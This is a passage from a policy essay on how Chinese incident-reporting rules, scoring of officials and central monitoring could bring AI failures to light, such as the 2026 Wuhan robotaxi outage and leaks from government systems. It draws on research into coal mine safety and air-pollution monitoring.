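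China's main rules for reporting computer system failures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to "network operators", meaning the owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services through them. Under the rules, incidents include software and hardware faults as well as attacks, if they harm a system or its data and have a bad effect on the country, society or the economy.

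The rules sort incidents into four grades, and operators have to report only the top three. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's guide, lists the thresholds that matter most to ordinary companies. An incident usually becomes reportable if it does any of the following:

- leaks the personal information of more than 1 million people
- causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan
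- disrupts an essential service, such as transport or medical care, for more than 100,000 people or 30 per cent of a prefecture's population
- leaks important data in a way that seriously threatens national security or social stability

The deadline depends on who runs the system.

| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | the department that protects it, and the police | 1 hour |
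| Central Party and state bodies | their own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Everyone else | the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

A county government would normally fall in the last row. The operator can send the basic facts first and explain the cause later, but must submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

The rules set no fines of their own, so regulators punish operators under other laws. Zhong Lun notes that fines under the Personal Information Protection Law can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover. Penalties are heavier if late, false or missing reports lead to serious harm. Government offices that fail in their reporting duties are dealt with under the cybersecurity accountability system, according to China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the rules.

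An operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter punishment or none, which gives operators less reason to hide incidents.

The rules still leave an operator a lot of discretion. The operator grades its own incidents, and the reporting deadline starts only when it becomes aware of one, so it may never start for a county that doesn't read its logs. A software supplier may notice a leak first, but the rules require it to tell the county, not the regulator. Anyone else can report an incident through a national hotline, 12387, but only if they know about it.

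The threshold of 1 million people is also high for a county. China has about 1.4 billion people and 2,862 county-level units, so the average unit has fewer than 500,000 residents. An AI agent could leak every resident's welfare record in such a county, and the size of the leak alone would not trigger the four-hour reporting deadline. Regulators might still classify the records as important data, and the Personal Information Protection Law separately requires notifying regulators of leaks, regardless of this threshold.

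### Errors by systems that are working normally

The cybersecurity rules are least suited to AI errors that happen while the system is working normally. If a chatbot drafts a reply that cites a nonexistent rule, the network is still running, the data are intact and no one has attacked anything, so an official could reasonably conclude that no cybersecurity incident has occurred.

Even if a regulator stretched the definition, the harm would often fall short of 5 million yuan in direct losses. If a faulty model wrongly cut off 1,000 households from a benefit of 600 yuan a month, their losses would total 600,000 yuan a month and take more than eight months to pass 5 million, assuming the regulator counted lost benefits as direct losses.

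The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents uses a wider definition, which covers data that someone alters, destroys, leaks or misuses and includes harm to the rights of individuals. The plan applies to industry and information technology, so it could cover a factory whose AI agent sends customer files to a stranger. It would not obviously cover a welfare office, and it does not cover bad advice based on accurate data.

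### Rules for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the only kind of AI for which lawmakers have begun to decide who is responsible for mistakes. On 25 August 2026, China's legislature began reviewing draft amendments to the Road Traffic Safety Law. The draft would require self-driving cars to pass a test on following traffic rules before using public roads. If a car broke a rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible. A company that blamed something other than the self-driving function would have to prove it, FintecDaily reported.

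The burden of proof matters because the company holds much of the evidence police need after a driverless crash, including whether the self-driving function was on, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for and what its system detected. The company could leave things out of those records, but under the draft it would gain little by losing them altogether.

The draft concerns traffic violations, however, and a car that stops because its system has failed may not have broken any rule that a company would expect to be held responsible for. A separate national standard on self-driving systems covers such failures more directly. According to a July commentary on ifeng, the version that officials finished preparing in June 2026 requires a car to act sensibly on its own when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

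### The night of the Wuhan outage

Passengers and other road users made the Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026 public by calling the police.

One passenger's car turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault, offered a refund and suggested getting out. The emergency system cut off every call from another passenger's car, and that passenger rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng. A police officer said the doors opened but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Reuters cited local media reports of people stuck for nearly two hours.

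Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders across the city.

The outage may not have been a reportable cybersecurity incident. A software failure can count as one, but a fleet of about 1,000 cars, each completing 20 trips on a good day, makes about 20,000 trips a day, far below the threshold of 100,000 people. The company could reach that number only by counting everyone stuck in traffic behind its cars. Whether it had to report the outage made no difference in this case, because the police already knew.

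### The permit freeze

The central government's response extended beyond Wuhan. In April, the industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with driverless taxis and told local governments to review their operations and tighten safety monitoring. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. This account comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Caixin separately reported that regulators had ordered self-reviews and that several companies had slowed their expansion, which makes Bloomberg's account more credible.

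The review ended in late June, and regulators gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had meanwhile lowered its barriers to entry and begun to explore opening the whole city to driverless taxis. A serious failure in another city therefore did not make Shenzhen more cautious for long, at least in its published rules.

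Robotaxi service recovered more slowly in Wuhan. Residents saw Baidu's cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers, and in August some residents could book rides in outlying districts. But in November Wuhan officials told a resident that the company was still testing in one development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). The August rides may have been part of the testing, or the company may have scaled them back.

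The freeze was a heavy penalty for a failure that injured nobody, and it fell on companies and cities that had done nothing wrong. It gives operators a strong reason to prevent another outage, but it may also discourage them from admitting a fault that no passenger has noticed, because they now know one outage can halt expansion across the country.

### What anyone has said about the cause

The police called their finding of a system failure preliminary. The agent who spoke to the stranded passenger blamed the network. The ifeng commentary, which named no source, attributed the outage to lost contact between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that made each car stop where it was.

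An industry insider quoted by the Shanghai outlet The Paper also thought that a safety mechanism had probably stopped the cars. Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco had stopped in a similar way in December 2025, after a power cut disabled traffic lights. The explanation is plausible, because stopping is often the safest option on a quiet street for a car whose system can't determine how to proceed, though not on an expressway. The new standard's clause on lost communications doesn't confirm this explanation. The industry ministry published a draft of the standard in February, before the outage, so the clause may have nothing to do with Wuhan.

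By late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish its findings but had not set a date. China's rules on workplace accidents, which may not have applied to an outage without casualties, normally give investigators 60 days, or up to 120 if the government in charge grants an extension. The 120-day limit would have ended on 29 July.

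Baidu may have stayed silent to protect commercial secrets or to avoid revealing a weakness in the cloud platform that could help an attacker. The city may also have been reluctant to embarrass a company whose fleet it had promised to help expand. The central agencies could demand answers, but other cities with similar fleets could not.

In August, Baidu updated the notice in its booking app to tell passengers that the technology was still being tested and could fail because of network faults, hacking or power cuts. Passengers accept those risks when they order a ride.

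### Earlier crashes and pauses

Baidu's service in Wuhan had failed on a smaller scale before. In July 2024 several cars stalled and held up traffic, and in August a map fault interrupted the service. Bloomberg described the 2026 freeze as at least the second that regulators had imposed over a Baidu-related incident. The earlier one began in late 2024 and lasted several months. Bloomberg links it to protests by Wuhan residents who feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and does not mention a crash.

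On 6 December 2025, a driverless taxi run by the bike-sharing company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, Hunan, and trapped one underneath. Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) quotes an industry insider who thought it might be the first known serious injury in a crash involving a driverless taxi in China. Hello suspended the service. Five days later, neither the company nor the local authorities had published an account of the crash, according to Yicai's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. In November, another Hello car in Zhuzhou had failed to stop immediately after a collision.

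Later that month the New York Times reported that China had delayed plans to mass-produce self-driving cars after a fatal accident involving assisted-driving technology. The OECD's public list of AI incidents includes the report as *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025). The reported delay affected production, not permits for driverless taxis.

Bystanders filmed the car in Zhuzhou, and the videos spread online before officials gave any account of the incident. Officials in Zhuzhou and Wuhan could delay an explanation, but they could not pretend that nothing had happened.

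### Failures with fewer witnesses

Other AI failures would leave far less to film. The table compares the Wuhan outage with four hypothetical cases. The entries on blame are guesses based on how Chinese officials assign responsibility elsewhere.

| Failure | Who would notice | Who would have to report it under the cybersecurity rules | Who would probably take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis stop in traffic | passengers, other drivers, police | the operator, if enough people were affected | the operator, and perhaps the city |
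| An AI agent leaks welfare records | the attacker, and the county if it checks its logs | the county, if the leak was large enough | county leaders |
| A fine rests on an invented rule | the resident, if they look the rule up | probably nobody | the official who signed |
| A medical model misses cancers | patients, months later | probably nobody | the doctor |
| A policing model picks out the wrong people | the people stopped, who would not know why | probably nobody | an officer, or nobody |

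Officials have the clearest motive to hide the leak. An attacker could take over an agent in the way the OpenClaw alerts described and copy the records without interrupting any service. The county might find out only when criminals started using the data, and residents would struggle to trace a fraudulent phone call to one of the many offices that hold their details. Under the Party's cybersecurity rules, superiors can hold even the county's top leader responsible for a large leak. The rules also punish concealment, but a leader who thinks discovery is unlikely may still choose not to report the leak.

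An invented rule is easier to expose, because any resident or lawyer who looks up the rule cited in the letter will find that it does not exist. Most people will not check, particularly if the fine is small. When someone does, the office can cancel the fine and call it a clerical mistake. This would be partly true, since an official did sign the letter, but it would hide the possibility that the same chatbot had drafted hundreds of other letters.

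The harm from a faulty medical model could stay hidden without anyone lying. Suppose a hospital scans 400 patients a year who have cancer, and its doctors would normally miss the cancer in 20 of them. Now suppose the doctors start to rely on a faulty model and miss 28. Chance alone would produce 28 or more misses in about one year in twenty, so the hospital's managers could easily attribute the increase to random variation. Each patient would see only their own late diagnosis and would probably blame the doctor. Someone would have to compare several hospitals that used the same model, or follow one hospital for years, to find the pattern.

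The mistakes of policing models can also look like successes. If the police send more patrols to a neighbourhood on a model's recommendation, they will find more offences there, and the records will seem to confirm that the model was right. People whom the police stop and release know that they did nothing wrong, but they do not know that software selected them, and the police hold the records that could show it.

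In the last three cases, the most likely problem is that nobody looks for faults. A hospital that has never compared its missed cancers with another hospital's does not know whether it misses too many. Officials can hide a fault only after they discover it, but they then have more reason to hide it, because they must also explain why they did not find it earlier. The first person to notice a fault will often be a junior employee or a contractor, which is the main argument for protecting people who report.

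### Is any concealment documented?

None of the real incidents described here is a documented case of officials hiding an AI failure from their superiors. Police in Wuhan confirmed the outage quickly, and the central agencies intervened within weeks. The failure to explain the cause publicly would be evidence of concealment from superiors only if it emerged that the city or Baidu had also misled the investigators or the ministries.

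Public lists of AI incidents cannot show how common concealment is, because they depend heavily on press reports. The AI Incident Database lists the Wuhan outage and an alleged collision with a pedestrian under Baidu's name, and OECD's *Robotaxi Accident in Zhuzhou Injures Two Pedestrians, Sparks Regulatory Concerns* (2025) covers the Hello crash. These lists capture street accidents well but will miss a leak that no journalist hears about.

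A lack of exposed cases is stronger evidence against a cover-up when that kind of failure is hard to keep secret. If a driverless taxi failure had a 50 per cent chance of exposure even when officials tried to hide it, the chance that five such failures all stayed secret would be about 3 per cent. A lack of exposed cases would then be good evidence that officials had hidden few or no failures of this kind.

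If each wrongful benefit decision had a 2 per cent chance of exposure, officials could hide 100 of them and there would still be a 13 per cent chance that none had come out. The 2 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. But if exposure is that unlikely, a record with no known errors is only weak evidence that welfare offices using AI have hidden few of them.

The families bereaved at the Lijiawa coal mine at least knew that something terrible had happened, but a family that loses a benefit because of a faulty model may believe it was never entitled to the money.

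## Changing what officials are scored on

If local officials neglect AI safety because they get no credit for it, the obvious remedy is to include it in their scores. China scored officials on coal mine deaths in the 2000s and began scoring them on carbon emissions in 2026. The ceilings on mine deaths show how such scores can go wrong, but coal mining also provides the best evidence that competition between officials can make people safer.

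### When cities competed on coal mine safety

Shi and Xi (2018), in *Race to Safety*, followed coal mine deaths in 163 Chinese cities, quarter by quarter, from 2001 to 2011. They asked whether a city's deaths moved with those of the other coal cities in its province, whose leaders answered to the same superiors and competed for the same posts. Their basic equation is:

ln(1 + own deaths) = β × average of ln(1 + rivals' deaths) + other factors

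The 1 is there because many cities had no deaths in a given quarter, and zero has no logarithm. The other factors include coal output, lasting differences between cities, nationwide changes in each quarter and each province's own trend. Shi and Xi estimated that β was between 0.33 and 0.38. When deaths in rival cities were 10 per cent lower, a city's own deaths were roughly 3 to 4 per cent lower in the same quarter. The link with rivals' deaths one quarter earlier was about half as strong.

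Deaths in cities up to 300 kilometres apart had little or no link if the cities were in different provinces. This suggests that the link comes from rivalry rather than from shared geology, coal prices or mining technology, which cross provincial borders. Within a province, the link was stronger between cities of similar income, whose leaders are more likely to be rivals for promotion.

The link with rivals' earlier deaths also grew stronger when the central government made work safety a higher priority. In 2005 it raised the work safety regulator to the rank of a ministry and set out punishments for officials, up to provincial leaders, after severe accidents. The link then rose from about 0.09 to about 0.25. Cities with more deaths than their provincial average responded four to five times as strongly as the others. The link was about half as strong where the Party secretary was born in the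 province, which fits Jia and Nie's evidence that local ties helped mines and officials collude.

Party secretaries aged 54 to 58 responded no more strongly than others, even though this was their last good chance of promotion. This result fits the promotion explanation less well, and Shi and Xi suggest that growth was still these secretaries' main concern. A provincial crackdown could also have pushed all of a province's cities in the same direction. When Shi and Xi controlled for everything that affected a whole province at once, the same-quarter link remained, but the link with earlier deaths became too imprecise to interpret.

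Shi and Xi did not estimate how many lives the rivalry saved. National coal mine deaths fell quickly from 2003, and they also fell relative to output, so the decline was not simply due to less mining. Rivalry could have enlarged the effect of other measures. If a new rule on its own would cut every city's deaths by 10 per cent and β is 0.35, the cities' responses to one another would raise the total cut to about 15 per cent. Rivalry can also weaken safety, because a leader whose rivals' mines become more dangerous can relax without falling behind.

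Cities may also have hidden deaths when a rival reported good figures. Shi and Xi repeated the analysis without the fourth quarter, when Fisman and Wang had found signs of manipulation, and the link hardly changed. It was also no stronger in cities far from the provincial capital, where concealment is presumably easier. False reports are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but neither test would detect cities that hid deaths all year round.

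The rivalry did not extend to deaths in factories, construction and other kinds of mining, although the same leaders were responsible for them. Coal had its own regulator and far more press coverage. Shi and Xi argue that local governments take safety seriously only if superiors have a reliable measure of it and give it enough attention when they decide officials' careers. There is not yet a reliable measure of AI safety.

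Driverless taxis come closest to having a safety measure that officials could be scored on, because a province or the central government could compare cities by the number of collisions and stalled cars per million kilometres. A city could improve its rate by sending empty cars around quiet roads at night, so the comparison would have to count only trips with passengers.

### What an AI version of the carbon rules could measure

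In April 2026 the Party and the State Council published *碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法*, rules for assessing every province each year on its carbon emissions. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, had approved them in February. An expert quoted in *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials* called this arrangement extremely rare in climate policy.

The assessment has five control indicators: total emissions, the fall in emissions per unit of GDP, coal use, oil use and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. Nine supporting indicators cover fields such as industry, transport and construction. For each one, the responsible national department decides only whether the province met the target. A province that meets all fourteen is rated "excellent". A province fails if it misses one control indicator, even if it meets the other thirteen indicators, or if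 it misses three supporting ones. All other provinces pass.

Party and government leaders share responsibility, so a Party secretary cannot leave the matter to the governor. The National Development and Reform Commission runs the evaluation under the guidance of the Organization Department, which it consults on the grades. A province that fails has 30 working days to send the central leadership a plan for correcting the problems. The results also go to the Party's discipline commission and serve as an "important reference" for promotions.

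The rules do not set how much a fail counts against good results in other areas. Takshashila's *The Beautiful China Paradox* raises the same problem with a parallel scheme for the environment, because a provincial leader must also protect jobs, growth and the electricity supply.

The carbon rules deal with false data better than the early smog scores did. Provinces assess themselves, but the commission can inspect them on site and hire third parties to verify their figures. A province automatically fails if its falsified data seriously distort the result.

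An AI version could use control indicators that superiors can verify, such as:

- the share of high-risk public AI systems that an outside body tested before launch
- the share of serious incidents that officials reported on time
- the share of security flaws found in a national scan that officials fixed by the deadline

Supporting indicators could cover hospitals, schools, transport and welfare offices separately. One indicator might be the share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch.

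The first difficulty would be the data. Carbon assessments rely mainly on national statistics, and burning coal leaves traces in sales and power records. There are no comparable statistics on AI in government. A province with 200 high-risk systems could test 100 of them, leave the other 100 off its list, and report that it had tested every system. An assessment would need a reliable register of systems before any percentage meant much.

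AI failures are also hard to add together. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, but it is hard to weigh stalled taxis against a leak of welfare records. A province could score well by preventing many small failures while ignoring the risk of a rare, serious one.

Beijing assesses provinces under the carbon rules, and provinces must pass the work down, so the county that bought a faulty chatbot may face a stricter and cruder target than Beijing intended. Dong Xiucheng, an economist quoted in *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*, warns that some regions may meet carbon targets by abruptly cutting production. The AI equivalent would be to switch systems off shortly before an assessment. This would do little harm if the system was just a convenience, but if a county had replaced its hotline staff with AI, nobody would answer callers.

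### The 2026 campaign on officials' performance

Between February and August 2026 the Party ran a campaign to teach officials a "correct view of governance performance", meaning which achievements they should want credit for. The launch notice focused on leaders at county level and above, especially the heads of governments and Party committees. It told them to look for rules that encouraged the wrong kind of achievement and revise or scrap them. At a meeting on 24 February, the Party group running the campaign told localities to apply its demands when choosing new leaders from province to township.

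Analysts quoted in The Star's *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* thought the campaign might show that Beijing wanted to play down headline growth figures. The cases the Party published in June concerned falsification and money. In the largest, Nanning, the capital of the southern region of Guangxi, inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan.

Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going*, reports that Nanning gave 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies free of charge. Officials later valued each plot, and the companies paid the city "land allocation fees". The finance department recorded the money as revenue and then returned it to the companies as compensation for land. One plot went through this process as many as 18 times.

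An auditor who checked only whether the money had arrived would have found that it had. An AI safety score could be false in the same way if a city paid a real company to run a real test that was so easy no system would fail it. A new scoring rule would also not remove Nanning's motive. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) links the deception to pressure to meet economic targets while a long property slump was sharply reducing cities' usual income.

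In another of the June cases, officials in Jiuquan, a city in Gansu, labelled a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from government bonds. The third June case, from Zhejiang, concerned hidden debt. The discipline commission separately publicised five cases in which leaders had pursued showy results. In one, a county Party secretary made environmental officials treat polluting chemical plants leniently. None of these eight cases involved AI.

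When the campaign ended, Xi called for better "differentiated" assessment, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). Chen argues in *Improving the Performance Evaluation System* that scoring different places by one standard encourages blind competition and duplicate projects, so rich regions should be judged more on innovation and farming regions more on food. Chen also complains that having too many indicators makes officials spend their time producing reports.

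Differentiated assessment could mean that superiors stop comparing a farming county's AI work with Shenzhen's. This would help officials like the one in eastern China who felt she had to keep talking about AI although her province had little industry for it. But a county with few AI projects still needs to run them safely, so the safety standard for a medical chatbot should not vary with local income.

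The Party judged its campaign a success, but there is no independent measure of its effect. In late October, a Central Committee decision still listed a skewed view of performance among the faults of a small number of officials, some of them senior. Huang Jianfa of the Organization Department told a press conference that the decision also has a clause on improving how the Party assesses performance. The campaign could still lead to new scorecards, but Xi's published instruction set no new weights.

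### Four ways to change the score

Beijing could change how it scores officials in at least four ways. The evidence on AI is indirect for all of them, and the entries on how officials might game the scoring are inferences from other fields.

| Change | How it might help | Nearest evidence | How officials could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for a serious AI accident | growth could no longer make up for an accident | coal mines after 2005, death ceilings | hide the accident or grade it as minor |
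| Credit for safety work | checking would earn points, as launching does | a village clean-up drive in Henan | do only the work that inspectors see |
| No adoption counts in rankings | officials would have less reason to rush | growth targets after 2014 | compete on another number |
| Penalties that follow officials to new posts | leaders would answer for faults that appear later | discipline cases of 2026 | spread the blame or keep old faults quiet |

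A veto is the simplest option to explain and gives officials the strongest reason to prevent accidents but, like the death ceilings, a strong reason to hide them. It is also a poor way to tell careful officials from careless ones. If a careful city has a serious AI accident once every five years on average and a careless city has them twice as often, the careful city has about an 18 per cent chance of triggering the veto in any given year. The careless city has about a 33 per cent chance, so its leader would avoid a penalty about two-thirds of the time.

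The veto would work best for driverless vehicles, since a crash in the street is hard to conceal. For leaks and wrongful decisions, a veto for concealment would be safer than one for the incident itself, because officials would lose more by hiding an incident without losing more by reporting it. The carbon rules already do something similar by failing a province that falsifies its data. Officials could still avoid the veto by never looking for faults, since nobody could prove that they had concealed a fault they didn't know about.

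Giving officials credit for safety work avoids punishing them for bad luck, but they may do whatever earns points with the least effort, as happened in Xi county, Henan province. A 2023 notice from the discipline commission describes how the county scored its villages on tidiness, with daily bulletins, weekly rankings, fortnightly comparisons and monthly rewards and punishments. Officials had weeds along the main roads cut to about ten centimetres. In one roadside village they had 12 houses painted white and fitted with grey tiles but left the rest alone. Back lanes elsewhere stayed dirty.

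A city scored on the number of AI tests could likewise test its public chatbot every week and never examine the tool its welfare office uses. More frequent inspections would not necessarily help, because Xi county had plenty of them. Choosing systems at random and scoring what the tests find would be better. Superiors could also reward offices for the faults they find and fix, though an office might report dozens of trivial faults or leave easy ones in place to discover later.

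One advantage of removing adoption counts is that it requires no new measure of safety. In the earlier example of a mayor with 100 hours of staff time, halving the reward for launching services doubled the time spent checking them, even though nobody scored the checking. The closest evidence comes from growth targets. Local governments inflated these less after Beijing put less emphasis on growth in 2014, though the slowing economy may have caused part of that change.

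No published scorecard is known to award points for AI use, so superiors might have to stop asking for adoption figures and praising the places that lead. That would be hard while the State Council has its own adoption target. Cities could turn to other totals, such as AI revenue or the number of filed models, and they would still want tax from AI companies. Some useful systems, such as those that detect gas leaks, would also arrive later. Still, this change is probably the least likely to make officials falsify safety records, because it adds no reward or penalty based on those records.

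Penalties that follow officials after they change posts deal with a different weakness, which is that leaders often leave before a fault appears. Suppose an AI system has a hidden fault with a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident each year. If the leader who approved it leaves after three years, the chance of an accident is 27 per cent during that leader's term and 65 per cent within ten years. If an accident does happen in those ten years, punishing only the current leader would miss the responsible one more than half the time.

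The Party already punishes some officials for what they did in earlier posts. One of the discipline commission's five cases concerned Long Yong, a vice-mayor of Panzhihua, in Sichuan, who had led one of the city's districts between 2013 and 2021. Long had held dozens of events to attract investors and signed deals worth billions of yuan, of which less than 7 per cent materialised. But the commission accused all five officials of other serious violations too. The cases therefore do not show that reckless projects alone would have ended their careers, and an honest but careless mayor might not feel threatened.

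AI makes old decisions harder to judge, because a company may have updated the system several times since the leader left. Successors may also have neglected the system, as Luo and colleagues' findings on abandoned policies suggest. A former mayor promoted to a provincial post could use that position to hide an old failure. Other officials would protect themselves by having a committee approve every system, so that no one person was responsible.

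Harsher penalties also conflict with another Party promise. Xinhua's *How the CPC turns clean governance into momentum for capable officials* (November 2026) reported that the Party would support officials who met setbacks or criticism because of bold moves. Chen likewise wants superiors to separate honest mistakes in new fields from rule-breaking. For AI, the dividing line could be whether a leader ignored a warning, for example by launching a hotline that had failed its tests. This would be fairer than punishing every accident, but it would give leaders a reason not to order tests that might produce a warning.

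## Changing who checks, who reports and who decides

If a hotline was never tested, its leader can't be accused of launching it after it failed its tests. Leaders lose that protection once somebody else decides what to test. China could therefore change who checks AI systems, who reports their faults and who decides what to buy, while leaving officials' scores as they are. It has made a similar change for air pollution, where the central government took control of the monitors away from the cities whose leaders it was judging.

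### Taking the monitors away from the cities

The central government connected 74 major cities to its new monitoring network in 2013, 87 more in 2014 and the remaining 177 prefecture-level cities on 1 January 2015. It used a formula based on population and built-up area to decide how many monitors a city needed, and a simulation of buildings, traffic and wind to place them. Hourly readings went straight to the central government. Greenstone and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped once cities could no longer edit the figures.

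Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, asked whether the monitors also made cities enforce the rules. The figures here come from their 2020 working paper. They used 55,000 enforcement records from the 177 cities in the last group to compare factories within 10 kilometres of a monitor with factories farther away. Once the monitors were running, the yearly chance that a city would act against a nearby factory for air pollution rose by 0.78 percentage points, or 60 per cent of the average. Enforcement of water and waste rules did not change.

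Cities also chose their targets better. They punished the heaviest polluters near monitors more often and more severely, and they acted more in dry years, when there is less rain to clean the air. Axbard and Deng found that each additional monitor in a city was associated with at least 13 per cent more factories facing action and about 3 per cent less pollution, as measured by satellite. The monitors seem to have worked only where the mayor still had a chance of promotion. Better information made the existing score more effective, so it might do little where a score does not affect anyone's career.

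Officials also learned where the monitors were. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, found that pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), the effect on a whole city's pollution was small and could have been chance. Axbard and Deng's result need not conflict with this, because they compared cities that had more monitors with cities that had fewer. Adding monitors leaves a city fewer unwatched places to neglect, which automating existing monitors does not do.

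At first the cities still maintained the new monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. During 2016 the environment ministry handed the stations to six private companies, which it chose and paid itself. Axbard and Deng found that readings then matched the satellite data more closely, though they are cautious about how much of the improvement the handover caused.

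The ministry had tried to prevent cosy relationships by giving each company cities scattered across several provinces, but it did not stop the companies from selling other services to the cities whose air they measured. Fisman and colleagues found that, after the handover, the chance that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring company in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a starting rate of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

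According to a conference presentation of *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a city's reported fine particles (PM2.5) fell by 6 per cent after it signed such a contract, but the satellite data did not change. Cities also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, the contracts undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement from the handover in those cities. Fisman and colleagues infer collusion from the timing, without direct evidence of a deal. The inference is reasonable, because an honest reason for the contracts would not explain why only the ground readings improved.

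### What a national body could see of local AI

The AI equivalent of an automatic monitor would be a log that goes directly to a national body. Whenever a government chatbot answered a resident, the system would send that body the question, the answer and the model version before the local office could delete anything. The national body could also put its own questions to the system at any time. Regulators already receive test accounts when a company files a public AI service, and they could keep using them after approval. They would sometimes have to pose as ordinary users, because a company that recognised a regulator's account could make its service answer that account more carefully.

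The workload seems manageable. Suppose 1 per cent of a county chatbot's answers cite a rule that does not exist. A reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Doing this every month for all 2,862 county-level units would mean reading about 860,000 answers. At five minutes each, this would take about 450 full-time reviewers. Finding reviewers who know each county's benefit rules would be harder than paying them.

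A log would miss whatever happens outside the system. In the office of the eastern official who spoke to Nikkei Asia, most staff had moved from DeepSeek to Doubao within a year. If staff elsewhere use such a tool on their own phones and paste the result into a letter, the official system's log would not record it. The log also would not show whether the official who signed a drafted reply had read it, or whether a patient whom a medical model had cleared turned out to have cancer. Offices might respond as the cities did, by using the monitored chatbot carefully and moving awkward cases to a tool outside Beijing's view. HKUST advises regulators to combine monitor readings with other data, and AI logs would similarly need to be combined with outside records, such as appeals, complaints and later diagnoses.

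Collecting the logs would create a new risk, since residents tell government chatbots about their illnesses and debts. A single national archive would be more valuable to an attacker than any one county's records. Collecting only a sample would reduce this risk, because most of the conversations could stay where they are.

### Inspectors who come and go

Beijing can also send its own inspectors. Between December 2015 and the end of 2017, central teams visited every province in turn to check how local governments controlled pollution. According to *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020), each team stayed for about a month, inspected companies without warning and opened hotlines for residents. The province then had to publish a plan for fixing the faults the team had found. Over the two years, the teams punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials to account.

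Karplus and Wu followed 973 coal power plants in six provinces, using the air monitor nearest to each. Sulphur dioxide fell by 25 to 27 per cent while the inspectors were in the area and returned to its old level within two to three months. It returned soonest around plants that answered to the central government. These plants had cut pollution as much as the others during the visit, but cities have difficulty disciplining companies that outrank them.

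The central government could have seen the pollution come back, because its own monitors were recording it, and Karplus and Wu ask why it returned anyway. Perhaps nobody in Beijing was assigned to watch the figures after the teams left, or perhaps cleaner air all year would have cost more than the government was willing to pay. Either explanation would also be a problem for AI logs, which will not protect anyone unless the people who receive them act.

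Other studies reached different conclusions about whether the effects of inspections last. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the benefits of the first round persisted, mainly for coarse particles and sulphur dioxide. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found that inspections had limited effects and did not significantly reduce sulphur dioxide. Karplus and Wu have the most convincing evidence on how power plants behave, because they measured the air close to the chimneys, but it is less informative about the rest of a city.

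Inspections can also affect places that the inspectors do not visit. Zhou, Feng and Chen (2021), in *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System*, found that fine-particle pollution fell by 5.92 per cent in uninspected cities next to inspected ones in the same province. Neighbouring cities in other provinces showed no significant change.

Permanent supervision has a better record than visits, though the evidence covers a different pollutant. *Does central supervision enhance local environmental enforcement?* (Zhang, Chen and Guo, 2018) found that a programme of special central monitoring cut organic water pollution from the selected factories by at least 26.8 per cent.

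An AI inspection would be easier to prepare for than a pollution inspection. A power plant has to pay to run its scrubbers for a month, but an office could assign extra staff to review a chatbot's answers, or switch off its riskiest features, and reverse both the day the inspectors left. Repeat visits might not help much. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Wu found that the central inspection teams had less effect when they returned two years later, because plants had learned how seriously to take them.

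Choosing inspection sites by lottery would make visits harder for officials to predict. If inspectors drew ten of the 334 prefecture-level units at random each month, including any they had just visited, each unit would have a 3 per cent chance of a visit every month and about a 31 per cent chance of at least one over a year. A city that had just been inspected would have no reason to relax.

### Assessors whom nobody can shop for

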